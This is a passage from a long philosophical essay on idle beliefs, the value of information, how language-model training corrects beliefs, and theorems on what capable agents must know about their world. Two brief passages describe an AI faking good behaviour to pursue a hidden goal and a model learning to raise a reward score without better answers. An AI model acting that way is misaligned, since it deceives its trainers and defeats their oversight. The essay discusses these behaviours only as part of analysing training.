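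Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out Good's proof. Let *g*(*k*, *j*) be the part of act *j*'s expected value that comes from the case where the result is *k*. An agent that chooses without looking at the result must pick one act for all results, so its expected value is max*ⱼ* Σ*ₖ* *g*(*k*, *j*). An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, so its expected value is Σ*ₖ* max*ⱼ* *g*(*k*, *j*). The second value can't be smaller, because the agent that looks can ignore the result and choose as it would have without looking. The two are equal when one act is best whatever the result.

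Skyrms found that Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) credits Janina Hosiasson with the first published proof, from 1931.

Suppose the robot with a credence of 0.3 and no van gets a forecast that will move its credence to 0.25 or 0.35, with equal probability. The robot will fit the cover either way, so the forecast is worth nothing to it. A better forecast is "dry" on half of all days and "doubtful" on the rest. Rain follows 10% of "dry" forecasts and 50% of "doubtful" ones. The robot now leaves the cover off after "dry", which cuts its average loss from 0.14 to 0.09, so this forecast is worth 0.05 a day.

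The better forecast also reveals a difference between the two robots that had looked the same. When the overconfident robot hears "dry", Bayes' rule lowers its credence from 0.95 to about 0.83. That is still far above 0.2, so it fits the cover and goes on losing 0.14 a day. Its error was harmless only while there was nothing to learn. Whether a belief is idle therefore depends on the evidence an agent will meet as well as on its choices, because a credence also determines what the agent will conclude from new evidence. Worse, the robot can work out in advance that no forecast will change its mind about the cover, so by its own reckoning it has no reason to read one.

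Good's theorem holds only on average, so a true piece of evidence can still lead someone to a worse choice. Pettigrew imagines a person who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to them, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out is worth 7 on average, so they would stay in. Then they learn, correctly, that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so they go out, but it is windy and they get 6 instead of 8. The theorem also assumes that the agent trusts itself to use the result well and that looking for evidence doesn't change the situation. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up.

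No result of checking an idle belief would change any choice, so the value of information is zero. A rational agent that cares only about the outcomes of its choices therefore has no reason to check such a belief, and has a reason not to if checking takes any time or resources.

Levinstein shows that an agent's expected choices also influence what it investigates when several inquiries would be useful. Suppose Alice gives her baseball team a 0.5 probability of having won. She can either find out who was pitching, which will move her to 0.75 or 0.25, or take a 20% chance of learning the result. Finding out who was pitching gives her the lower expected penalty under the Brier score (0.1875 against 0.2), but the chance of learning the result does under the logarithmic score (about 0.55 against 0.56). Which score suits an agent depends on the bets it expects to face, so two equally rational agents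 who expect different bets can investigate different questions and remain ignorant of different facts.

### Why the robot still avoids the alley

The robot's mistake about the alley behind the station persists for another reason, which economists study using the two-armed bandit problem, named after a slot machine with two levers. A gambler must learn which lever pays better while losing money on every pull of the worse one.

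Suppose now that the alley is sometimes blocked by parked vans instead of a locked gate. The main road gets the robot to its customers on time on half of all days. The alley does so on 80% of days if it is good and 20% if it is bad, and the robot's credence that it is good is 0.6. The robot therefore calculates a 0.56 probability of being on time by the alley, and tries it. If a van is in the way, its credence that the alley is good drops to 0.12/0.44, or about 0.27. The probability of being on time by the alley is now only 0.36, so a robot that thinks one day ahead returns to the main road permanently. If the alley was in fact good, this mistake means 0.3 fewer on-time deliveries a day, on average, for as long as the robot works.

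With these numbers one success cancels one failure, so the robot gives up as soon as its failures outnumber its successes. When the alley is good, the chance that this ever happens is 0.2/0.8, or one in four. A more patient robot will accept some late parcels to learn more about the alley. If it values each day's deliveries at 90% of the previous day's, its best plan is to keep trying until its credence falls below about 0.16, which takes two more failures than successes. This robot makes no mistake in its reasoning, but it still has a one in sixteen chance of abandoning a good alley.

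Michael Rothschild reached the same conclusion about shops in "A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing" (1974). A shopkeeper who doesn't know how demand responds to price can experiment optimally and still settle permanently on the wrong price.

The value of information distinguishes this case from an idle belief. At a credence of 0.27, the robot would gain about 0.08 on-time deliveries a day, on average, if a passer-by told it for certain which kind of alley it was. The answer is therefore useful to the robot, but the only test available to it isn't worth running. Learning the distance to the Moon would gain it nothing. Under Schervish's formulas, too, the alley error has a large loss and the Moon error has none, but the formulas can't be used to determine whether the agent will ever notice an error.

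Beliefs about other agents can prevent their own correction in the same way. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow doorway every day, and ours always waits, losing one minute. If it went first, it would lose nothing if the other gave way and nine minutes if the other didn't. Going first therefore has a lower expected loss only if our robot's credence that the other would refuse is below 1/9. Its credence is 1/2, so it waits. The other robot would in fact always give way, but ours never goes first, so it never finds this out.

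Drew Fudenberg and David Levine called this situation a self-confirming equilibrium in 1993. Each player does what is best given its beliefs, and everything that happens agrees with them, but the beliefs may be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes. In a Nash equilibrium, the more common concept in game theory, our robot would also have to be right about the untried move.

### Accuracy for its own sake

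Many philosophers would object that an error can be bad without harming the person who holds it. In 1998, James Joyce argued for judging credences by how close they are to the truth, regardless of what anyone does with them. This became the programme of accuracy-first epistemology, which treats accuracy as the only thing that makes one set of credences epistemically better than another. Pettigrew, one of its main defenders, writes that credences represent the world as well as guiding choices, and that representing it well gives them value "regardless of whether we need them to help us choose".

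This changes the value of checking an idle belief. Pettigrew presents a 1997 theorem by Graham Oddie that is like Good's but replaces the outcomes of choices with a strictly proper measure of accuracy. Evidence then has positive expected value whenever it might change a credence, even if it can't change any choice. The weak forecast that moved the robot's credence from 0.3 to 0.25 or 0.35 was worthless for deciding about the cover, but it reduced the robot's expected squared error from 0.21 to 0.2075.

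Accuracy-first philosophers can care about some truths more than others. Pettigrew would rather be slightly more accurate about the fundamental nature of reality than much more accurate about how many blades of grass are on his neighbour's lawn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives a similar example, in which being right about fundamental physics counts ten times as much as being right about the grass in Hyde Park. But these weights measure importance, not use. Most people will never make a choice that depends on fundamental physics, so their beliefs about it are idle, yet on this view those beliefs still matter a great deal.

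Levinstein replies that closeness to the truth is not enough to determine how to measure accuracy. Suppose an urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. The simplest way to measure inaccuracy is to add up the distances between credences and truth values. By that measure, a person with a credence of 1/3 in each colour scores 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A person with a credence of 0 in each colour scores only 1, and so counts as more accurate, even though they are certain that none of the three balls will be drawn. Proper scoring rules avoid this absurd result, but Levinstein finds it hard to see why a pure concern for truth would rule out the simple measure. Even if it did, infinitely many proper rules would remain.

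If accuracy matters because it improves choices, he has an answer to both problems. Proper rules are the right ones because averaging over an agent's possible choices produces them, and the agent's own expected choices determine which proper rule to use. He claims that the purely epistemic programme has not yet given an explanation that his account can give, but not that the programme must fail.

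Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019), in *Epistemic Decision Theory’s Reckoning*, go further and argue that accuracy-first philosophers have no right to put numbers on epistemic value. Economists can measure how much more someone likes oranges than apples by offering lotteries between them and seeing which ones the person takes. This method relies on the person's preferences, but accuracy-first philosophers say that epistemic value doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. If Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler are right, we can't put a number on how bad the robot's mistake about the Moon is, though it could still be worse to be wrong than right.

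In practice, the two sides disagree about whether the robot has a reason to look up the distance to the Moon. A robot that valued accuracy for its own sake would look it up if that took little enough effort. Pettigrew describes how an agent could set an exchange rate between accuracy and practical success to decide how much success to give up for greater accuracy.

The practical difference between the two views shrinks when an agent is unsure what it will have to do. If it can't rule out any choice, every threshold has some weight, and these weights define a strictly proper scoring rule by Schervish's theorem. The agent will then see some value in any evidence that might change its credences, as Oddie's theorem says. But if it thinks the relevant choices are very unlikely, that value will be tiny, and the agent will leave the error in place if checking takes even a little time or effort.

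## Can a belief be corrected without guiding any choice?

The delivery robot has no reason to look up the distance to the Moon, but its makers could still correct its figure by training it to predict text. A rational agent would choose its checks by the value of the information they provide, but a learner in training doesn't choose its checks.

Yudkowsky's item 21, on MIRI's website, allows for a belief to be corrected without guiding any choice. He writes that reality hits back "via predictive losses", which are penalties for predicting badly, and he doesn't mention failed actions. He can therefore reject the pragmatist premise that only action exposes error. An idle belief might still escape correction, but only if it affects nothing the learner has to predict and conflicts with nothing else the learner believes.

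### How pretraining corrects a belief

In pretraining, a language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of a text. The training program then calculates a loss of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually comes next. The loss is 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, 0.69 for 0.5, and 0 for 1.

The program then uses gradient descent: it calculates how a small change to each number in the model would have affected the loss, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers it. In the standard design, the model gives each candidate a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The upward push on the true candidate's score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that candidate. The push is 0.99 when *p* is 0.01, and almost zero when *p* is close to 1. Confident mistakes therefore get the strongest correction, even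 though no choice depended on them.

This process tests a belief about the Moon's distance whenever a text mentions that distance, and sometimes when a text only depends on it. A physics exercise might ask how long moonlight takes to reach the Earth and give the answer as 1.3 seconds. A model that relied on the robot's figure of 38,400 km would predict 0.13 seconds and incur a large loss. A false belief escapes correction only if it makes no text in the training data harder to predict. The beliefs that can escape are therefore about facts too rare in text for a model to learn, or about the model's own workings, which the writers of its training text could not have described.

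### A test against what people write

The loss measures how well a model predicts text, and text can be wrong. Suppose seven in ten texts on some subject repeat a myth and the other three state the truth. A model that gives the myth a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives it 0.05, because the myth is false, has an average loss of 2.11. Gradient descent will push the second model's probability towards 0.7.

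A historian of superstition can predict that people will repeat a myth without believing it. But pretraining doesn't directly reward a model for distinguishing prediction from belief, and early language models often repeated myths when asked a plain question. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely given the text the model learned from. They contrasted them with ordinary failures to learn, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 for 1,241 × 123 (the right answer is 152,643). As a model gets better at predicting text, it should make fewer arithmetic mistakes but produce more imitative falsehoods.

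To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model, the largest GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, while a person with internet access answered 94% of a sample of 250 truthfully. Larger models generally did worse. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a medium-sized GPT-3 answered that it would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The comparison is a little unfair to the largest GPT-3, because Lin and colleagues had tried many of the questions on it and dropped those it consistently got right. However, larger models did better on questions with the same wording that didn't involve misconceptions, which supports their explanation.

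Many of these falsehoods were probably idle in the people who wrote them down. GPT-3 wrongly answered that first cousins can't marry in California. Hardly anyone who believes this has wanted to marry a cousin there, so the mistake has rarely spoiled anyone's plans. Other popular errors are self-protecting. Someone who stops cracking their knuckles because they believe it causes arthritis will never find out that it was harmless. Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing such beliefs when people write them down. It also passes on well-tested beliefs, such as those in a repair manual by a mechanic who has fixed hundreds of engines. A model can therefore benefit, without acting, from what other people learned from the consequences of their actions, but it benefits little on subjects where nobody's actions depended on being right.

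Text can also be out of date. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent papers that journals had withdrawn. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly classified the paper as not retracted. They classified only 28 of 34,070 sound papers as retracted. Few papers are retracted, so a model that always answers "not retracted" will seldom be wrong.

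The original TruthfulQA results no longer describe the best models. According to a 2025 update, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the strongest model then available was probably close to human level, and larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones, even with only pretraining. But models with only pretraining still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, so later training seems to account for much of the improvement. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, all the models tested consistently rejected eleven vaccination myths, even when the user claimed to firmly believe them.

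Some of the apparent improvement on TruthfulQA could come from the wording of the answers. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the new version's answers, such as length and number of negations. It distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time without using the questions. They add that the true answer to a question about a myth often needs a "no".

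A model may have the right belief and still not use it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, showed eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside routine requests such as writing tasks. The models corrected 80% to 99% of the claims shown alone. Inside a task, they went along with some of the claims they had just corrected, from 19% for the best model to 90% for the worst. They were partly being obedient, since the requests discouraged unsolicited comments. Chen and colleagues also looked inside one of the models and found that the false words were about as surprising to it in both settings. Training had apparently corrected that model's belief, even though the correct belief didn't guide what it wrote in those tasks.

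### What checkable rewards add

Reinforcement learning can test a model against something other than people's writing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training in which a program checked the model's final answers to mathematics problems and ran its code against a set of tests. One version, trained only on rewards from such checks, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition. If a model has a false belief about what a programming command does, its code will fail even if many web pages repeat the mistake.

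Rewarding a model for correct answers during training gives it feedback from consequences, because giving an answer is a choice and the reward depends on it. A belief that would be idle in the model's later work may therefore guide a choice during training, but only if somebody writes a question about it whose answer a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that such rewards suit mathematics and coding but capture only a narrow notion of quality. A program can check a historical date against an answer key, but then the model is again learning from what somebody wrote. An essay on why a war began, or advice to a friend, usually has no answer key.

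DeepSeek scored answers to such requests with a second model, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. The scoring model rewards answers that seem helpful to a judge, so a false belief that the judge shares would not lower the score. DeepSeek used these scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because with longer use the model being trained could learn to raise its score without giving better answers.

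Forecasts can be checked against what happens. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had a model give probabilities for events using only information from before they happened, and rewarded it with a proper scoring rule once the outcomes were known. Its Brier score improved by 27%. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a similar system that stores a model's forecasts and trains on them when the results come in. Under such training, a popular misconception gives a model no advantage unless it helps predict events. But the method tests only beliefs that bear on events whose outcomes people will record, which excludes many beliefs about the past.

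### Correction by inference

A false belief may also conflict with a learner's other beliefs. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), Quine argued that our statements about the world are tested against experience together, not one by one. A prediction usually follows from many beliefs, so when it fails, we can infer only that at least one of them is false. Quine concluded that people can keep any belief, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs. It also follows that experience can count against a belief that nobody was trying to test.

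Suppose the robot has never read an accurate figure for the Moon's distance but knows that the Moon is 3,474 km wide. From 38,400 km away, the Moon would be about 5 degrees across. The robot's camera shows that it is about half a degree across. The robot could resolve the mismatch by changing its estimate of the distance, but it could also decide that the Moon is only 347 km wide.

If the robot also knows the law of gravity and the mass of the Earth, it can work out that a moon 38,400 km away would circle the Earth in about 21 hours. The real Moon takes about 27 days. Assuming a smaller Moon doesn't explain the difference, but correcting the distance solves both problems. The more the robot knows that bears on the distance, the more of its other beliefs it would have to change to keep the wrong figure, even though it never uses the figure in a delivery.

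The robot would still have to do the calculation, and if it cares only about parcels, it has no reason to. Defenders of Yudkowsky's contrast reply that training teaches a model general ways of reasoning, rather than giving it beliefs one at a time. A flaw in one of these would cause errors in many subjects, including some that training does test, so correcting it there would improve the model's beliefs elsewhere. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about skills in item 8 of his list, arguing that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

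Experiments on transfer partially support this argument. In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Its score on a coding test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the problems involved almost no programming. Its score on a set of hard science questions stayed at 43.4%, possibly because those questions require facts as well as reasoning, but the science scores varied between training runs without a clear pattern. The model improved much less at open-ended conversation than one the researchers had trained on conversations.

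In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 physics research problems from specialists who had not published the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 49 of them using web search and software tools. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with the model's answer.

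The model can't have got those answers by imitating the specialists, because the specialists had them wrong. Weaker models did make mistakes by imitation on the same test. One problem was to adapt a published calculation about a five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions, and two of the models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

So a model that learned physics largely from human writing can be right where human experts are wrong. But this offers limited reassurance about idle beliefs. The problems all had definite, checkable answers, like the tasks that reinforcement learning rewards, and the model worked on each one because someone had asked it to. We can't tell from these results whether it would notice a conflict among beliefs that nobody had asked about.

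### When the evidence fits more than one account

Good reasoning can't settle a question if the evidence fits several answers equally well. Suppose a curve *f*(*x*) passes exactly through measurements taken at *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ. Then so does

*f*(*x*) + *c*(*x* − *x*₁)(*x* − *x*₂)…(*x* − *x*ₙ)

for any number *c*. The added term is zero at every measured point and can be enormous between or beyond them. No reasoning about the measurements alone will reveal *c*.

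Most people would choose *c* = 0 because it gives a simpler curve, and in physics the simpler curve has often turned out to be right. But a preference for simplicity helps only where the truth is simple. It might help a learner find the law of gravity, but not the number of people who lived in a particular village in 1840.

It also fails when a falsehood is as simple as the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability a model gave to that solution and all the possible wrong ones. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0%, so it had partly filtered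 them out. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

Krestnikov summarizes the result as "models compress text, not reality". It does not always hold, since smaller models didn't filter out even the random errors, and one consistent false rule of a different design lost out to the truth. The models were also much smaller than current ones. But larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, also gave the truth a smaller share when they could learn which error would appear with which problem. People's misconceptions are often consistent in this way, because people learn them from each other.

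### Does reality do the correcting?

Some of Yudkowsky's critics object that a loss function chosen by the designers, not reality, corrects a model during training. If the designers made half of the training examples about good behaviour, the model would be penalised for behaving badly just as it is for getting facts wrong. On this view, training corrects whatever its designers decide to score, so beliefs have no special advantage over goals.

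Yudkowsky's defenders reply that good behaviour can hide the wrong goal. An AI that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might decide that pleasing its trainers was the best way to get the chance, and would then score as well as an AI with the intended goal. They add that learning one factual subject helps with others, whereas an AI that has acquired half of human values is under no pressure to acquire the rest. The critics answer that training can supply this pressure. An AI that has learned never to lie, for example, will lose points in the rare cases where people think a lie is right, and so will learn the exceptions.

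Whatever the answer about goals, the critics seem right about how training corrects beliefs. If every text gave the Moon's distance as 38,400 km, gradient descent would teach a model the wrong figure just as efficiently as it teaches the right one. The true distance affects the loss only because astronomers measured it and people wrote down the result. Likewise, the leaking porch at number 9 soaks the parcels every time it rains, but this won't correct the robot's belief unless somebody records the damage and the robot learns from the record.

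Designers choose a model's training texts and questions, so they have a large influence over which of its idle beliefs training will test. But some false beliefs are harder to protect from correction than others. Designers might only have to change one line to protect a wrong figure for the village's population in 1840. To protect the wrong distance to the Moon, they would also have to alter what the model reads about gravity, the length of the month and the Moon's size in the sky.

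## What must a capable agent get right about its world, and what may it get wrong?

We can't check every belief a capable agent learned in training, but we can infer some of them from how well it performs. If the delivery robot gets nearly every parcel to the right door on time, its map of the streets must be roughly correct, though its beliefs about the Moon could be completely wrong. Since 2020, researchers have proved theorems that make this inference exact. They assume that an agent is good at pursuing some set of goals and work out how wrong its world model could still be.

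### Different models, same plans

Suppose the robot's whole world consists of a depot, a shop and an advertising sign that it can see from both. The sign is either red or blue, so the world has four possible states. Every minute the robot either waits or drives from the depot to the shop. It earns one point for reaching the shop, which ends its day, and each minute of waiting multiplies the value of that point by 0.9. The sign changes colour every minute, but the robot believes that it never changes.

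To plan, the robot estimates the value of each state under a given policy, meaning how many points it can expect, after discounting, if it starts there and follows that policy. A standard method is to begin with a rough estimate *v* for every state and improve it with repeated updates:

new *v*(*s*) = expected value of [*r* + γ*v*(*s*′)]

Here *r* is the reward for the next step, *s*′ is the state the robot ends up in, and γ is the discount, 0.9 for this robot. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two world models value equivalent if they give the same updates for a particular set of policies and a particular set of functions *v*. An agent that plans with only those policies and functions will make the same plans with either model.

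The policy "always drive" is worth one point from the depot, whatever colour the sign is, and the robot's false model gives it the same value as the true model. But suppose the robot also has to evaluate the policy "drive only when the sign is red", starting when the sign is blue. The sign will turn red after a minute, so the policy is worth 0.9. In the robot's model the sign stays blue forever, so the policy is worth nothing, and the two models are no longer equivalent.

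Always driving is the best policy in both models, so the robot always drives and still loses nothing by its mistake. Its belief about the sign is idle, even though that belief would make it misjudge a policy it has no reason to adopt.

Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and they worked out how fast. It takes 24 numbers to describe how the robot's little world behaves, because each of two actions in each of four states leads to four possible states, whose probabilities must add up to 1. If the agent evaluates *m* policies with *k* functions, none of them redundant, the number of dimensions in which a model can still vary is at most

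|S| × (|S||A| − *mk*)

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With two policies, the limit is 16 for two functions, 8 for three, and 0 for four. At 0, only the true model is left, and the robot can no longer be wrong about the sign.

Real agents rarely need so much. In a follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) required only that a model give the right final value for each policy. Many models usually meet this weaker condition for every possible policy, and all of them lead to optimal plans. A model can be completely wrong about how a feature of the world behaves if that feature doesn't affect the value of any of the policies considered. Grimm and colleagues argue that the game-playing program MuZero learns its model under roughly this condition.

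Their guarantee of optimal plans holds only if the model is right about every policy that doesn't use randomness. If the model is wrong about even one, that policy may be the best, and the model may undervalue it. The robot's belief about the locked gate is an error of this kind, because the robot is right about every route it uses but wrong about the one through the alley.

The best policy for a single goal reveals little about the world. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, imagined an observer who knows only how many states and actions a world has. They calculated that seeing which policy is best for one reward function gives this observer information equal to the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, but it takes 1,900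 separate probabilities to describe such a world.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

An agent that can pursue many goals has to know much more. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved this in *General agents contain world models* (2025) for agents that always see the current state and don't randomize. They assume the world has a finite number of states and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. What happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action, with probabilities that never change. A world model here is a set of estimates of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

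A goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order, each either now, at the next step, or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, *n*. Goals can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve some goal half the time, this agent achieves it at least 40% of the time.

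The proof uses either-or questions. Suppose the alley behind the station is clear on 80% of the robot's attempts to use it. The robot's owners tell it to make 25 attempts, and it chooses what counts as success by turning left or right as it leaves the depot. If it turns left, it must get through at most *k* times, and if it turns right, more than *k* times.

When *k* is small, a robot that knows the alley should turn right. Turning right succeeds 62% of the time at *k* = 19, but at *k* = 20 turning left is the better choice and succeeds 58% of the time. An observer who sees the robot switch at 20 can estimate, without visiting the alley, that it is clear on 20/25, or 80%, of attempts.

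Ramsey's bets measure people's credences in a similar way, but Richens and colleagues assume the agent does well, so they can recover the true probability and not just the agent's belief. A robot that thought the alley was clear only 60% of the time would switch at *k* = 15. It would then succeed on fewer than 2% of its tries when it could have succeeded on 98%, so it wouldn't count as competent. If we assume only that the agent chooses well given its beliefs, the same questions recover those beliefs, whether or not they are true.

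A less reliable agent gives less precise answers. At *k* = 20, the worse choice succeeds 42% of the time, about 73% as often as the better one. A robot with a failure rate of 0.3 could therefore choose either. Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate *P̂* recovered from an agent's choices satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Each attempt at the alley takes two sub-goals, one for trying it and one for the result, and the initial turn takes one more. Twenty-five attempts therefore make a goal of depth 51. If the robot never falls short of the best possible agent (δ = 0) and *P* is 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/50), or 0.1. Halving that error takes about four times the depth:

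| True probability | Largest error at depth 51 | At depth 201 | At depth 2,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

### Rare events and immediate goals

The bottom row of the table has the smallest error bound, but it is the least reassuring because the bound, 0.006, is six times the event's probability of 0.001. An agent could treat the event as impossible and stay well within the bound. The bound doesn't fall to 0.001 until the depth reaches about 2,000.

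The either-or questions show why. If an event has a probability below about 2.7%, it probably won't happen in 25 attempts. An agent that knows the true figure will therefore bet on "never" over "at least once", and so will an agent that thinks the event is impossible. The two agents also make the same choice for every other value of *k*. Richens and colleagues accept that there can be "low probability transitions that the agent is not required to learn", and think it makes sense that agents with limited foresight need to know only about the more common events.

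Whether such an error hurts an agent's performance depends on which goals it has to be good at. Suppose it can succeed either by bringing about the one-in-a-thousand event at the first attempt or by getting an even-chance event 20 times in a row, which has a probability of about one in a million. An agent that thinks the first is impossible will choose the second, and will be about a thousand times less likely to succeed. The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth *n*, including this one. But the proof uses only a small set of either-or questions like the one about the alley, and an agent that was good at those alone could be wrong about the rare event and still do just as well on them.

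At the other extreme, some agents have only goals that they must achieve at the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, studying its choices can't put any limit on the errors in its probabilities. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If one street leads to the right corner 90% of the time and another 10%, the robot takes the first street, and it would do the same if the figures were 51% and 49%. The researchers conclude that an agent with only immediate goals doesn't need a world model.

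*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) found a similar gap for agents that cannot see everything around them. If every test is an even bet on whether an event will happen, the agent should bet the same way whether the event's probability is 0.6 or 0.9. To recover the probability, we have to offer the bet at many different odds. Each new set of odds adds a threshold, which narrows the range of harmless errors, as with the rain cover.

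### Agents that randomize or can't see everything

Many trained agents choose partly at random, and few observe the whole state of their world. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to both cases, but with a looser bound on the error. At depth 51 and with no failures, the error can reach about 0.18 for an event with probability 0.5, compared with 0.1 in the original theorem. For a one-in-a-thousand event, it can reach about 0.066, which is 66 times the event's probability.

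The failure rate also has to be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin whenever it faces an either-or question picks the better option half the time, so it does at least half as well as the best possible agent, but we can learn nothing about the world from its choices.

Cifuentes also showed that much simpler questions are enough if the agent doesn't randomize, such as asking it to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. A robot that knows the alley is clear 80% of the time will bet on seven clear attempts in a row (21%) over a single blocked one (20%), but will prefer the single blocked attempt to eight clear ones in a row (17%). With enough such comparisons, we can work out the probability.

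Cifuentes points out that, in the extension to hidden states, an agent must know the world's probabilities to be competent, even if every state looks the same to it. This is because the goals are about what really happens, not what the agent sees. A blind robot that wanders at random will eventually try the alley 25 times, so its success depends entirely on whether it made the right choice at the start, and it may never find out whether it succeeded. If the goals were about the robot's observations instead, a robot that always saw the same thing could achieve them perfectly without knowing anything.

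Whether the robot must be right about the leaking porch at number 9 depends on how its goal is defined. If the goal is for the parcel to stay dry, the robot must be right about the leak to count as competent. It can be wrong about the leak forever if its goal is only to see a dry parcel on the porch as it drives away.

The agent in these theorems has one world to learn. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) considered an agent that might be in any of several worlds and has to work out which from experience. They proved that if two worlds call for different actions in the same situation, an agent that does well in both must remember something that distinguishes them. For instance, if the alley is blocked on market days, the robot has to keep track of whether it is a market day. But the proof does not require the agent to remember differences that never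 change the best action, such as the colour of the market stalls.

### When the world changes

An agent can know all the probabilities in its world and still be wrong about what causes what. Suppose a bridge ices over whenever there is a frost, and a robot that crosses it on those days is late. The robot can learn to take another route on frosty days without knowing whether the cold or the ice would delay it. But if the council starts salting the bridge to keep it free of ice, a robot that thinks the cold causes the delay will keep avoiding the bridge on frosty days, even though crossing it would no longer make the robot late.

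Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that copes with a large enough range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning a model of which things affect which and how strongly. They again look for the point at which a choice flips. They mix different changes to the environment in varying proportions and work out the causal relations from the mixtures at which the agent's best decision switches. The better the agent copes with the changes, the more accurate its causal model has to be.

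They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to find out how the ward differs, and so must already know how the treatment affects their diseases and symptoms to judge their risks well from the start.

The theorem covers only things that influence the agent's success. If ice on the river also drives away the swans, a robot that delivers parcels can be wrong about the swans. An agent can even be wrong about some things that do influence its success. For example, a robot that cares only about its average delivery time doesn't need to know about something that makes delivery times more variable without changing the average. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the conditions that its success depends on. Yamin and colleagues credit Ceriscioli and Mohan with a 2025 extension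 to cases where the decision does change them.

Richens and colleagues compared this result with their own and concluded that coping with a changed world takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. Frost and ice appear together, and the probabilities of what follows usually fit both the theory that frost causes ice and the reverse. An agent could therefore pursue every goal optimally in the unchanged town while having the causation backwards. The error starts to matter only when someone acts directly on only one of them, as the council did with its salt.

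### How well real agents fit the theorems

Together, the theorems support part of the optimistic case about idle beliefs. An agent that has to pursue more varied goals, plan further ahead and cope with more changes can be wrong about less without performing worse. But the theorems all depend on assumptions about competence that real agents don't meet exactly.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that an imperfect agent cannot meet some of these assumptions. Under the original bound, an agent that stays within a fixed failure rate below 1 on ever deeper goals must have an arbitrarily accurate world model. Lu and colleagues showed that an imperfect agent that chooses using only the current state and goal will exceed any such rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

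The method can still work when agents don't meet the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues tested it on agents that had learned from wandering randomly in a world with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tried, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Yet the world models recovered from the agents' choices were accurate on average, and the average error shrank with depth at about the rate expected from the theorem. A low average error can still include a few large errors, and the researchers computed it in a world small enough for them to check every probability.

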